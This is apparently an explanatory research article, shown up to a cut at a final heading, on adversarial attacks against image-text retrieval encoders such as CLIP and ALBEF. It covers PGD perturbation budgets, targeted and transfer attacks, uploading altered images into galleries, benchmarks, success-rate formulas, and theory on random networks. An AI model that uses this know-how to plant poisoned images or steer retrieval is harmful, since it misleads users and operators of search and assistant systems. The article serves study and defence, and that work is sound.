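# Adversarial attacks on image-text retrieval encoders and the role of pre-training

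## How image-text retrieval encoders work and how they are attacked

Image-text retrieval means finding the pictures that fit a sentence, or the sentences that fit a picture. Most current systems use encoders, neural networks that turn each picture and each sentence into a list of numbers (a vector), and then match items whose vectors point in similar directions. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a picture or a sentence, often too small for a person to notice, that changes its vector and therefore what the system returns. Image classifiers have the same weakness, and most of the attack methods come from research on them. Nearly all retrieval encoders have gone through several stages of training, so a further question is how much of the weakness comes from the network itself and how much each stage adds or removes.

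### Two networks and one shared space

The usual design is the dual encoder, which has one network for images and one for text, both producing vectors in a shared space. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its text network is a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its image network is either a ResNet, an older convolutional design, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and treats them somewhat like words. Each network ends in a linear projection to the same number of dimensions, and CLIP scales the resulting vector to length one to give the item's embedding.

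All embeddings have length one, so they differ only in direction. The cosine of the angle between an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$ is therefore their dot product, $u \cdot v = \sum_k u_k v_k$. It equals 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The system stores an embedding of each item in the collection being searched, called the gallery. It embeds the query, computes the cosine similarity between the query and every gallery item, and returns the few items with the highest similarity. The same pair of networks is used for text-to-image retrieval, where the query is a sentence and the gallery contains pictures, and for image-to-text retrieval, where the query is a picture and the gallery contains sentences.

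The design takes little compute because each network processes its input independently and the gallery only has to be embedded once. But a picture's embedding depends only on the picture, which also helps an attacker, because an altered picture has the same displaced embedding in every search of that gallery.

### What the training rewards

CLIP learns from batches of $N$ matching pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$ in the batch. The symmetric contrastive loss is

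$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term treats image $i$ as a query and measures how well it matches its own caption relative to all the captions in the batch. The second does the same with caption $i$ as the query and the images as candidates. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch compared its true pairings with more than a billion wrong ones.

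The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small lead in similarity counts. CLIP's training started it at 0.07, which multiplies similarities by about 14, so a caption that leads another by 0.1 gets about four times its weight. Radford and colleagues let the model adjust the temperature as it learned but capped the multiplier at 100, where the same lead gives a caption about 22,000 times the weight. Later runs also end up near the cap, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports learned multipliers between 80 and 92. The temperature doesn't affect the ranking at search time, because multiplying every similarity by the same positive number preserves their order.

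The loss rewards relative position, so a photograph of a dog has to sit closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch, but not necessarily very close to it. In trained models, image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. The loss depends on where a photograph's embedding lies, and no term directly penalizes how far it would move if every pixel changed slightly. Radford and colleagues varied their training images only by random cropping. Neither fact proves that small pixel changes move the embedding far.

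Newer dual encoders work on much the same principle as CLIP but are trained differently. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that judges separately whether each image-text combination in a batch matches, whereas CLIP's loss compares the captions with each other. It also adds captioning and image-only objectives. SigLIP 2 retrieves much better than CLIP. With image networks of the same type and resolution, it ranks the correct image first for 52.1% of captions in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, against 33.1% for CLIP.

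### Fused models

A dual encoder encodes an image and a text separately, then compares the two embeddings. A fused model also processes the image and text together. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju et al., 2021) introduced ALBEF, the best-known fused model. ALBEF has an image encoder, a text encoder and, on top of both, a multimodal encoder whose cross-attention layers combine each word with information from individual parts of the image. The image and text encoders are trained with a contrastive loss much like CLIP's, and the multimodal encoder is trained to predict whether an image and a text match.

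Running the joint judgment on every pair would be slow, so ALBEF retrieves in two passes. It first ranks everything by the similarity of the separate embeddings, as a dual encoder would, then re-orders the top candidates by the joint matching score. In Li and colleagues' tests on Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, the first pass alone gave an average recall (the share of queries with a correct item near the top) of about 91% for text-to-image retrieval. Re-ranking 128 candidates raised it to about 94%.

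So a fused model still contains a dual encoder, and an attacker who pushes the correct item out of the shortlist doesn't need to fool the second pass. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) report results consistent with this in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. When they altered only the image, attacking the full output of the image encoder hurt ALBEF's retrieval about as much as attacking that of the multimodal encoder. Forcing a specific wrong match is harder because the planted item has to get through both passes.

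TCL is a close relative of ALBEF. In *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2022) argue that matching images to texts does not by itself keep similar images near one another. TCL therefore adds a loss that pulls together the embeddings of two randomly altered versions of the same picture. This comes closer to training for stability under small changes, though random alterations are much milder than ones an attacker has searched for.

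### Training histories

An encoder's training history is the series of stages it has been through before anyone attacks it. Four histories matter here:

- Random and untrained. The weights are random draws and no learning has taken place. Such a network still produces embeddings, and retrieval with them is close to guesswork, but it shows what the architecture does on its own.
- Trained from random weights on the retrieval data. The encoder has seen only the dataset it will serve, which is usually small.
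- Pre-trained and frozen. The encoder has learned from a large general collection, and the user leaves its weights alone. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) is a recent example: it keeps the encoder fixed and changes only the scoring of candidates.
- Pre-trained and fine-tuned. The encoder starts from general pre-training and then trains further on a smaller or more specific dataset.

The terms "from scratch", "pre-trained" and "zero-shot" can mislead. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP "from scratch", meaning that neither network started with weights from an earlier model, but CLIP is a pre-trained encoder to someone who downloads it to search a photo archive. "Zero-shot" normally means that a model has had no training for the task, but Li and colleagues report zero-shot results on Flickr30K for an ALBEF model that they had already fine-tuned on COCO.

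The two networks can also be initialized and trained differently. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) labels each network with one letter: L for pre-trained and locked, U for pre-trained and still trainable, and u for randomly initialized and trainable. CLIP is "uu" in this notation. On the same four billion image-text pairs, a locked pre-trained image network with a new text network (Lu) reached 70.1% accuracy on the ImageNet classification test. Letting the pre-trained image network continue to learn (Uu) gave 57.2%, and starting both networks from random weights (uu) gave 50.6%. These results are for ordinary images and don't measure resistance to attacks, but they show that encoders described as "pre-trained" can behave very differently, and that changing how the networks are initialized and trained usually changes accuracy too. A study that finds one encoder easier to attack than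 another therefore has to rule out the other differences between them before attributing the result to pre-training.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Call the image encoder $f$, the text encoder $g$ and the original picture $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, one small number for each pixel value, that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t^{*})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

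where $t^{*}$ is the caption that the attacker wants the picture to match. This is a targeted attack, and the quantity being maximised is its target alignment. An untargeted attack needs only some wrong match, so it minimises the similarity with the correct caption, or just drives the embedding as far as possible from where it began. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the same pair of definitions for multimodal models in general, with a loss on the model's output in place of the cosine.

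The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The notation $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest single change anywhere in the picture, so a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between its darkest and brightest setting. Each change is small, but the attacker can coordinate changes across all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

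Budgets differ between studies. Zhang, Yi and Sang allowed 2/255, while Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), who made single images match many queries in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, allowed 16/255. Success at the larger budget is weak evidence of success at the smaller one. The budget is also only a rough measure of visibility, and a change of 16/255 may well be visible in a patch of clear sky. Sentences need a different kind of limit because words can't be changed by small fractions. Zhang, Yi and Sang let their text attack replace a single token (a word or piece of a word).

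The standard way of solving the problem for images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack on image classifiers, and it carries over to embeddings with only a change of objective. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that would most improve the attacker's objective.
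2. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in its favourable direction.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by clipping any value that has strayed too far from the original or outside the range of valid colours.

In symbols, with $J$ for the attacker's objective and $\Pi$ for the clipping,

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{(k)}))\big).$$

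If a pixel value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If an update would move it from 107 to 109, clipping sets it to 108. The second step uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each value separately, so even a value with little effect can change by the full amount without reducing how much the others can change.

The name includes "descent" because programmers usually minimise the negative of the objective, which is equivalent to maximising the objective. The number of repetitions varies as much as the budget. Zhang, Yi and Sang ran 10, and Zhang, Suya and colleagues ran 1,000.

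Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches for adversarial perturbations by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at very similar loss values, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so for large retrieval encoders the conjecture is a working assumption. A successful PGD attack produces an altered image that can be checked directly, but when PGD fails, a successful perturbation that the search missed may still exist.

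### A dog, a pyramid and two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to show what an attack does, although real embeddings have hundreds (ALBEF's have 256). In this example, the caption "dog" has the embedding (1, 0), the caption "pyramid" has (0, 1), and a photograph of a dog has (0.8, 0.6). The photograph's similarity with "dog" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and its similarity with "pyramid" is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so image-to-text retrieval returns "dog".

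Now an attacker runs PGD with "pyramid" as the target, and the embedding moves to (0.6, 0.8). The two similarities swap, so the system returns "pyramid", although a person still sees a dog. The embedding has turned about 16 degrees, but any turn beyond about 8 degrees would have been enough, since at that point the image is equally similar to both captions.

A third caption can make a targeted attack fail. For example, the caption "camel" could lie at roughly (0.2, 0.98). The original photograph has a similarity of about 0.75 with "camel", less than with "dog", so the system still matches it correctly. The altered photograph scores about 0.90 with "camel" and 0.8 with "pyramid", so the system matches it to "camel". That error would count as a success for an untargeted attack, but the targeted attack has failed because the photograph moved toward "pyramid" and matched a neighbouring caption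 instead.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the direction of retrieval. Suppose somebody types "pyramid" into a gallery that holds the altered dog photograph and a real picture of a pyramid at (0.28, 0.96). The real picture scores 0.96 and the dog 0.8, so the dog comes second. The displacement that changed the image-to-text result isn't enough for first place in text-to-image retrieval, where the altered picture competes with other pictures. High alignment with the target therefore doesn't guarantee success, which also depends on the rest of the gallery. Only measurements on real encoders can show whether a change of a few steps per pixel can turn an embedding by 16 degrees.

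### What the attacker can see

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights is in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have them, and Zhang, Suya and colleagues describe two alternatives. The attacker can create the altered image using a surrogate, an accessible model that resembles the hidden one, and hope that the image also works on the hidden model. Or the attacker can query the hidden system repeatedly and keep the changes that raise the similarity; Zhang, Suya and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries. Jain and colleagues add an intermediate gray-box setting, where the attacker knows one component, such as the image encoder, but not the rest.

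White-box attacks on retrieval are often realistic, since many systems run on encoders whose weights anyone can download. The attacker can compute the perturbation without knowing what else is in the gallery, although the altered picture's rank will depend on the other items. If a shop or social network accepts users' pictures, the attacker needs no access to the gallery beyond the ability to upload one.

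### One encoder in many systems

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, between June 2020 and August 2025. One version of CLIP, clip-vit-large-patch14, was the fourth most downloaded model over that period, with 2.1% of the total. That figure excludes downloads of models more than a year old, many of which come from automatic software that never really uses the models. The page with OpenAI's *Model Card* for this version has shown 6,420,782 raw downloads in a single month. The card lists any deployed use as out of scope, and advises against even experimental image search without thorough testing for the specific setting.

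Very different products use the same encoders. Product search, social media feeds and document search tools can all use embeddings to rank images, including scanned pages. Pinecone, a vector database company, has an image-search application that runs on its own variant of CLIP. Encoders of this family also supply the visual input for assistants that discuss pictures, one of the uses Tschannen and colleagues intended for SigLIP 2. Jain and colleagues point to the risk of this reuse, citing an attack in which images built against accessible encoders made Google's Bard assistant, a closed system, misdescribe them.

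A perturbation that works on a public encoder may also work on any system that uses that encoder unchanged. However, many system owners fine-tune the encoder, replace the text encoder or add a re-ranking pass, each of which changes the model the attacker has to fool.

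## Benchmarks and measures of attack success

Most experiments on attacking image-text retrieval use Flickr30K and COCO. Some use RoCOCO, which adds confusing captions and pictures to COCO, or ViDoRe, which consists of document pages. Researchers agree less on how to measure success. Three formulas are called "attack success rate", and in the worked example below they give 60%, 75% and 80% for the same outcome.

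### Flickr30K and COCO

Flickr30K has 31,783 images and COCO has 123,287, with about five captions per image. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Karpathy split, the usual division into training, validation and test images. The test sets have 1,000 images and 5,000 captions for Flickr30K, and 5,000 images and 25,000 captions for COCO. Attackers alter the test images within a limit on pixel changes, change a word in each caption, or do both, and then rerun the image-text searches.

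Both galleries are far smaller than a real photo archive. Neither dataset includes target captions, so each study of targeted attacks chooses its own. The datasets also count a caption as correct only for the photograph it was written for. If two photographs show a man on a surfboard, a caption written for the first counts as wrong for the second, even if it describes both accurately. An attack that swaps one photograph for the other therefore counts as a success, although a user would see nothing wrong.

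Each image has five correct captions, so an attack on image-to-text retrieval succeeds only if a wrong caption ranks above all five. In text-to-image retrieval, a wrong image only has to rank above the one correct image.

### RoCOCO

*RoCOCO* (Park, Um and colleagues, 2023) kept COCO's test queries and doubled the galleries by adding 25,000 captions that each differ from an original by one word, and 5,000 images that each mix an original with an unrelated photograph. To make the captions, the researchers replaced a noun whose removal barely changed the text embedding in four models, including CLIP. For example, "umbrella" might become "gun". The new word was either random, from the same category as the original, from a different category, or related to danger.

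Two measures supplement recall. The drop rate is the relative fall in recall at 1, and the Recall Score of Manipulated Samples (RSMS) is the share of queries that return an altered item first. With random replacement words, a fine-tuned version of BLIP, a pre-trained image-text model, fell from 81.9% to 48.4% recall at 1 in image-to-text retrieval, with an RSMS of 44%. All 14 models got worse. The smallest fall with random words was 15%, for VSRN, an older model without large-scale image-text pre-training. But VSE∞, which also lacks such pre-training, lost 43% to 47%, so these results show no simple link between pre-training and stability.

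RoCOCO measures how much fixed distractors confuse a model. It sets no pixel budget, and it is milder than a worst-case test because it does not search for the change that would hurt a particular model most. Its results on mixed images are also hard to interpret. Blending in 10% of an unrelated photograph reduced the recall at 1 of one version of CLIP by 39%, while blending in 20% reduced it by 29%. The score is therefore worst when the altered image is closest to the original, which is also when a mistake matters least.

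The most recent results come from Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, yet distinct*. They froze CLIP and trained small extra layers on COCO, called FAnchor, to keep only the information that a picture and its caption share. These are their image-to-text results with random replacement words:

| Model | Recall at 1, ordinary COCO | Recall at 1, RoCOCO | RSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
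| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 50.1% | 39.1% | 28.5% |
| CLIP, final projections fine-tuned | 58.6% | 44.3% | 30.1% |
| CLIP with FAnchor layers | 50.7% | 46.3% | 9.5% |

Fine-tuning the projections improved ordinary retrieval but did not make the model any less likely to retrieve altered captions. FAnchor resisted altered captions much better, but Park and colleagues chose which words to replace based on how much those words influenced other models, and captions written specifically to fool FAnchor could well succeed more often. The absolute numbers also depend on who ran the test. For the same version of CLIP without fine-tuning, Park and colleagues report an RSMS of 33.6%.

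### ViDoRe

ViDoRe tests whether a system can find the right document page, stored as an image, for a written question. *DistilVDR* (2026) lists 22 datasets across its three versions, with ten in the first, four in the second and eight in the third. The usual score is NDCG@5, which gives more credit when relevant pages rank higher in the first five results. According to *NanoVDR* (2026), the best models score above 90 out of 100 on the first version but only 59 to 65 on the second and 57 to 59 on the third. *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* (2025) explains that earlier tests were too easy because many questions reused exact phrases from the documents and most concerned a single page.

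The benchmark measures ordinary retrieval, so anyone studying attacks has to supply the altered pages, the budget and the targets. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) used the ten datasets of the first version and a separate collection of about 1.2 million page screenshots. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) used only one dataset from each of the first two versions. Some document retrievers, such as ColPali, keep many vectors per page and add up the best matches, so results for them don't carry over directly to encoders that produce one embedding per image.

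### Counting successes

Recall at k is the share of queries with a correct item among the first k results, and recall under attack is that share after the attack. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) reports recall under attack for three versions of CLIP. In one configuration, placing the same patch on every image reduced image-to-text recall at 1 to between 0.1% and 0.5%.

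The attack success rate at k usually looks only at queries that worked before. If $C_k$ is the set of queries with a correct item in the top k before the attack, and $A_k$ the set after it, then

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{|C_k \setminus A_k|}{|C_k|}.$$

Suppose an encoder matches 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and 200 of those matches survive the attack. If the other 200 images stay wrong, the possible measures are:

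| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall under attack | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Success among originally correct queries | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Fall in recall | 80% − 20% | 60 points |
| Queries without a correct match after the attack | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |

Papers use the term "attack success rate" for each of the last three measures. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, report the share of originally correct matches that drop out of the top k, which is 75% here. *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2023) subtracts the attacked result from the clean one, which gives 60 percentage points. *VEAttack* (2025) uses the share of all altered queries whose true match is missing from the top k, which is 80% and includes errors the encoder made before the attack.

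Other papers define the rate loosely, but readers can infer the denominator from the reported results. Lu and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of attacks that produce successful adversarial examples. A share of all 1,000 test images would be a multiple of 0.1%, but they report 52.45%, 11.57% and 77.16% for three attacks on ALBEF. These rates fit 503, 111 and 740 successes out of 959, presumably the number of images that ALBEF matched correctly before the attacks. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its rate as a share of all generated adversarial examples, but its 93.74% for PGD on ALBEF also fits a denominator of 959.

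Zhang, Yi and Sang seem to have measured attack success as the fall in recall. Their image-to-text rates for ALBEF on the same test set are all multiples of 0.1%, and one of their text-to-image attacks on COCO has a higher rate at rank 5 (47.11%) than at rank 1 (40.32%). If the rate counted queries with no correct match in the top k results, it could not rise with k.

Recall is not fully standardized either. *Assessing Brittleness of Image-Text Retrieval Benchmarks from Vision-Language Models Perspective* (Hendriksen, Yahya and colleagues, 2024) reports image-to-text recall of 60.5% at rank 1 and 42.2% at rank 5 for one model. Recall could not fall between rank 1 and rank 5 if one correct caption were enough, so these figures probably measure the share of the five captions that the model found.

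Success is simpler to measure for targeted attacks. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts an attack as successful when the altered image retrieves the attacker's chosen caption in the top 1 or top 5 results, or when the chosen caption retrieves the altered image at those ranks. The success rate is calculated over all attempts. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026), which applies the same idea to sound recordings, notes that a target already in the top k before the attack still counts as a success, though this is rare. In document search, the attacker may plant several pages, and the pixel-poisoning study counts a query as a success if any of them reaches the top k.

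### Why a random encoder breaks the success rate

An untrained encoder places images and captions in unrelated directions, so it matches them only by chance. The Flickr30K test set has 1,000 images and 5,000 captions, with 5 correct captions per image. The top caption therefore has a 0.1% chance of being correct, which gives one correct match on average across the test set. An encoder that returned the same caption for every image would also get exactly one right. Only about 10 images would have a correct caption in the top 10 by chance.

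If an encoder correctly matches only one image in about 1,000 before an attack, the usual success rate depends entirely on that image. The rate is either 0% or 100%, and it is undefined if the encoder matches nothing. The two other formulas contradict each other. Recall can fall by only about 0.1 points, which makes the encoder look almost immune, while the share of queries without a correct match is about 99.9% even before any attack.

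Measures that don't require initially correct matches still work, such as the embedding shift, $1-\cos(f(x), f(x+\delta))$, which needs no captions. The shift should be divided by the average distance between unrelated images, because a random network may map all images to a narrow range of directions, where even a small shift is large compared with the distances between images.

Another measure is the target's rank. The attacker picks one of the 5,000 captions at random and records its rank before and after the attack. In a random encoder the target starts at about 2,500 on average, so an attack has plenty of room to improve it. Targeted success at k, the share of attacks that bring the target into the top k, also works and has a chance level of k/5,000. The pixel-poisoning study uses a variant, reciprocal rank, which scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, and ignores everything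 below rank 100. In a random encoder, reaching the target shows only that the attacker can steer the embedding, because the encoder hasn't learned what any caption means.

### Recall that falls without an attacker

Hendriksen and colleagues measured how much ordinary changes to captions lower recall. They tried 13 kinds of change, including typos, synonyms and shuffled words, on CLIP and three other pre-trained models. Their score was the sum of recall at 1, 5 and 10. Averaged over the models, it fell by 23.3 on COCO when they shuffled all the words, by 18.9 when they swapped two neighbouring letters, and by 3.6 when they added "true is true".

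All four models showed similar drops in performance when captions were altered. One explanation is that the benchmark captions describe scenes only broadly. More detailed captions raised CLIP's image-to-text recall at 1 on COCO from 50.1% to 55.2%, but they reduced the drops for only 5 of the 13 changes on Flickr30K, compared with 10 on COCO. A weakness shared by the models would explain the pattern about as well, since all four were trained contrastively. Caption attacks should be compared with random changes of the same size, because their success rates otherwise include damage that any typo would have caused.

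Hendriksen and colleagues also propose giving items other than the official match partial credit in proportion to their cosine similarity with the query. This addresses the surfer problem, but it measures attack success poorly if the similarities come from the encoder under test, because a planted image with a high similarity would raise the score. Even without attacks, the metric can rank models differently from recall. In text-to-image retrieval on COCO, CLIP scores higher than ALIGN (1.66 against 1.60), although ALIGN ranks the right image first more often (22.9% against 16.2%).

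### From first place to second

Success at rank 1 is the same whether the correct caption slips to second place or falls to the bottom of the list. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that a slip to rank 2 or 3 has little effect on the overall system, so they also report success at ranks 5 and 10. When they used Lu and colleagues' method to build altered images and captions on ALBEF and tested them on CLIP, image-to-text success was 36.7% at rank 1, 19.8% at rank 5 and 12.4% at rank 10. Most of the images that lost their correct top match probably still had one among the first ten results. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) reports a similar drop on COCO for one attack, from 26.4% at rank 1 to 7.2% at rank 10.

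How much this matters depends on the use. A person scanning a page of results will hardly notice, but a program that uses only the first result, for instance to label a picture, will get the wrong answer.

### Settings that have to match

Two success rates are comparable only if they use the same formula, rank and direction of retrieval. Several other settings matter as much:

- The pixel budget. Lu and colleagues' attack, built on ALBEF and tried on TCL, had an image-to-text success rate of 45.4% at 2/255. When Li, Xu and colleagues ran it at 8/255, the rate was 87.9%.
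- The number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 50 lowered that 87.9% to 84.2%, so more steps don't always help against a model other than the one attacked.
- The gallery. With the same method and budget, success from ALBEF to CLIP was 36.7% on Flickr30K and 63.7% on COCO, which has five times as many competing captions (and different photographs).
- Changes to the text. In Lu and colleagues' tests from ALBEF to CLIP, PGD on the images alone had a success rate of 9.0%, changing one word per caption 29.3%, and their own attack on both 33.4%. The last figure says little about the image encoder.
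- Whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed it with the model's defence in mind. If an attack built for an undefended model fails against a defended one, that is only weak evidence that the defence works.

Even baselines in the same table may not be comparable. Li, Xu and colleagues report identical results for Flickr30K and COCO in seven of eight places for Zhang, Yi and Sang's attack built on TCL. This is very unlikely for two different datasets and looks like a copying error.

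## What theory says about random and trained encoders

An untrained encoder is the easiest to study mathematically because its weights come from a known probability distribution. For several types of random network, researchers have proved that a tiny, well-chosen change to the input can reverse the output. Theory about trained retrieval encoders is less complete, and most of it concerns the modality gap between image and text embeddings.

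### One random neuron

The simplest random network has a single output, a weighted sum of the pixel values, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ of these values. Standard initialisation gives the weights random signs and sizes of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.0026 here, to keep signals at about the same size from layer to layer.

With a budget of 8/255, an attacker raises every pixel value whose weight is positive and lowers all the others. The contributions then add up, and the score changes by

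$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \varepsilon\sqrt d \approx 0.0314 \times 388 \approx 12.2.$$

If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, most contributions cancel and the score typically changes by $\varepsilon$, or about 0.03. The original score is small for the same reason, usually about 0.5 in size for typical pixel values of 0.5. An attacker who chooses the directions deliberately could therefore reverse its sign by changing each pixel value by a third of one step.

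Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use a single neuron like this to explain why larger pictures are easier to attack. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the same budget changes its score by at most 1.7. For deep classifiers, an attack raises the loss, to a first approximation, by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. They prove that at initialisation this sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ in fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero.

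The proof assumes that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. It does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both types of CLIP image network have these connections, so for them the $\sqrt d$ growth is only a plausible extension of the theorem.

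### Random networks with more layers

A first-order estimate can fail if the gradient changes before the attack has gone far enough. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) rules this out for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input $x$ and almost any such network, following the gradient over a Euclidean distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ (ignoring logarithmic factors) reverses the sign of the output. This distance is about 0.5 for a typical picture, while a budget of 8/255 allows up to 12.2. The usual budgets are therefore much larger than this estimate, although the theorem doesn't specify its constants.

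*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for shrinking layers, but only for two-layer networks. If the input has length $\sqrt d$, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1. The gradient also barely changes within any distance much smaller than $\sqrt d$, so the network behaves almost like the single neuron above in that region, and one step of constant length is enough to reverse the output. With ReLU units, the proof also works with a direction that does not depend on the input, so adding or subtracting one fixed pattern can reverse the output for many different pictures.

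The proof requires a width well below exponential in $d$, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) finds that they are also vulnerable. Its theorems have no upper limit on width and allow almost any activation function, because they require the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction.

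Depth affects how sensitive a random network is to small perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that small adversarial perturbations exist in random ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is far narrower than the widest. The constant in the bound on their size grows exponentially with the number of layers. The paper also proves that a sufficiently deep random network is nearly constant. With a probability of at least 90%, its output has the same sign for every input of a given length, so an attack cannot flip the sign. This result requires at least $d^3$ layers, where $d$ is the input dimension, which is more than $10^{15}$ layers for an RGB image of 224 by 224 pixels. How sensitivity falls between these extremes is an open problem.

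All these theorems concern the sign of a single output, whereas an encoder has hundreds of outputs. The following application to retrieval is an inference from them. For two fixed captions with embeddings $v_1$ and $v_2$, the sign of $f(x)\cdot(v_1 - v_2)$ determines which ranks higher for picture $x$, and scaling $f(x)$ to length one does not change the sign. If $f$ is a fully connected ReLU network with random weights, this quantity is the output of a random network of the kind Bartlett and colleagues analysed. A small change to the picture can therefore, with high probability, reverse the order of any two given captions. A targeted attack needs more than this, because the chosen caption has to overtake thousands of others at once.

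### How much of this survives training

Proofs for trained networks are rare. Montanari and Wu cite one for two-layer ReLU networks that classify all their training examples correctly, but it holds only when there are at most $\sqrt d$ examples. For the image size used here, that limit is 388 examples, whereas CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs.

Experiments suggest that ordinary training leaves the weakness in place. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained classifiers on each size. After training, the gradients still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and classifiers for larger images were easier to attack, though accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Training on attacked images weakened the dependence on image size. The gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, and the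 gap widened during training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training data, a network's gradients tend to revert to how they were before training.

Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. For most of 1,000 test cases, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original image, while the images had a norm of 28. These were small classifiers, though, and training with a contrastive loss on hundreds of millions of captions could change the gradients differently.

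### The cone effect

Random networks have another property that matters for retrieval: they squeeze their outputs into a narrow range of directions. In a very wide random ReLU layer, two inputs at an angle $\theta$ leave at a smaller angle $\theta'$, where

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)\cos\theta.$$

Bartlett and colleagues use this formula to show that very deep random networks are nearly constant. Two inputs at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and about 0.87 after ten, which corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. Small angles shrink much less, and two inputs that start 5 degrees apart are still about 4.6 degrees apart after ten layers. The effect of a small change therefore grows with depth, relative to the distance between unrelated pictures.

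*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this squeezing the cone effect and measured it on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. In a ResNet with random weights, the embeddings of two pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Training widens the cone but does not remove it. The average was 0.56 for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, 0.47 for CLIP's Vision Transformer and 0.51 for its text network. Random noise used in place of pictures also produced a cone, so the cause lies in the network. The effect depends on non-linear units, since random networks without them showed little of it.

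The direction of the cone depends on the random draw of the weights. Initialising the same model 25 times and embedding the same data each time produced 25 distinct cones. In deep networks, the share of an output's variation that comes from the draw of the weights rather than from the data is provably close to 100%. The two networks of a dual encoder therefore start with their images and texts in different cones, so the modality gap exists before any training.

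### How contrastive training keeps the gap

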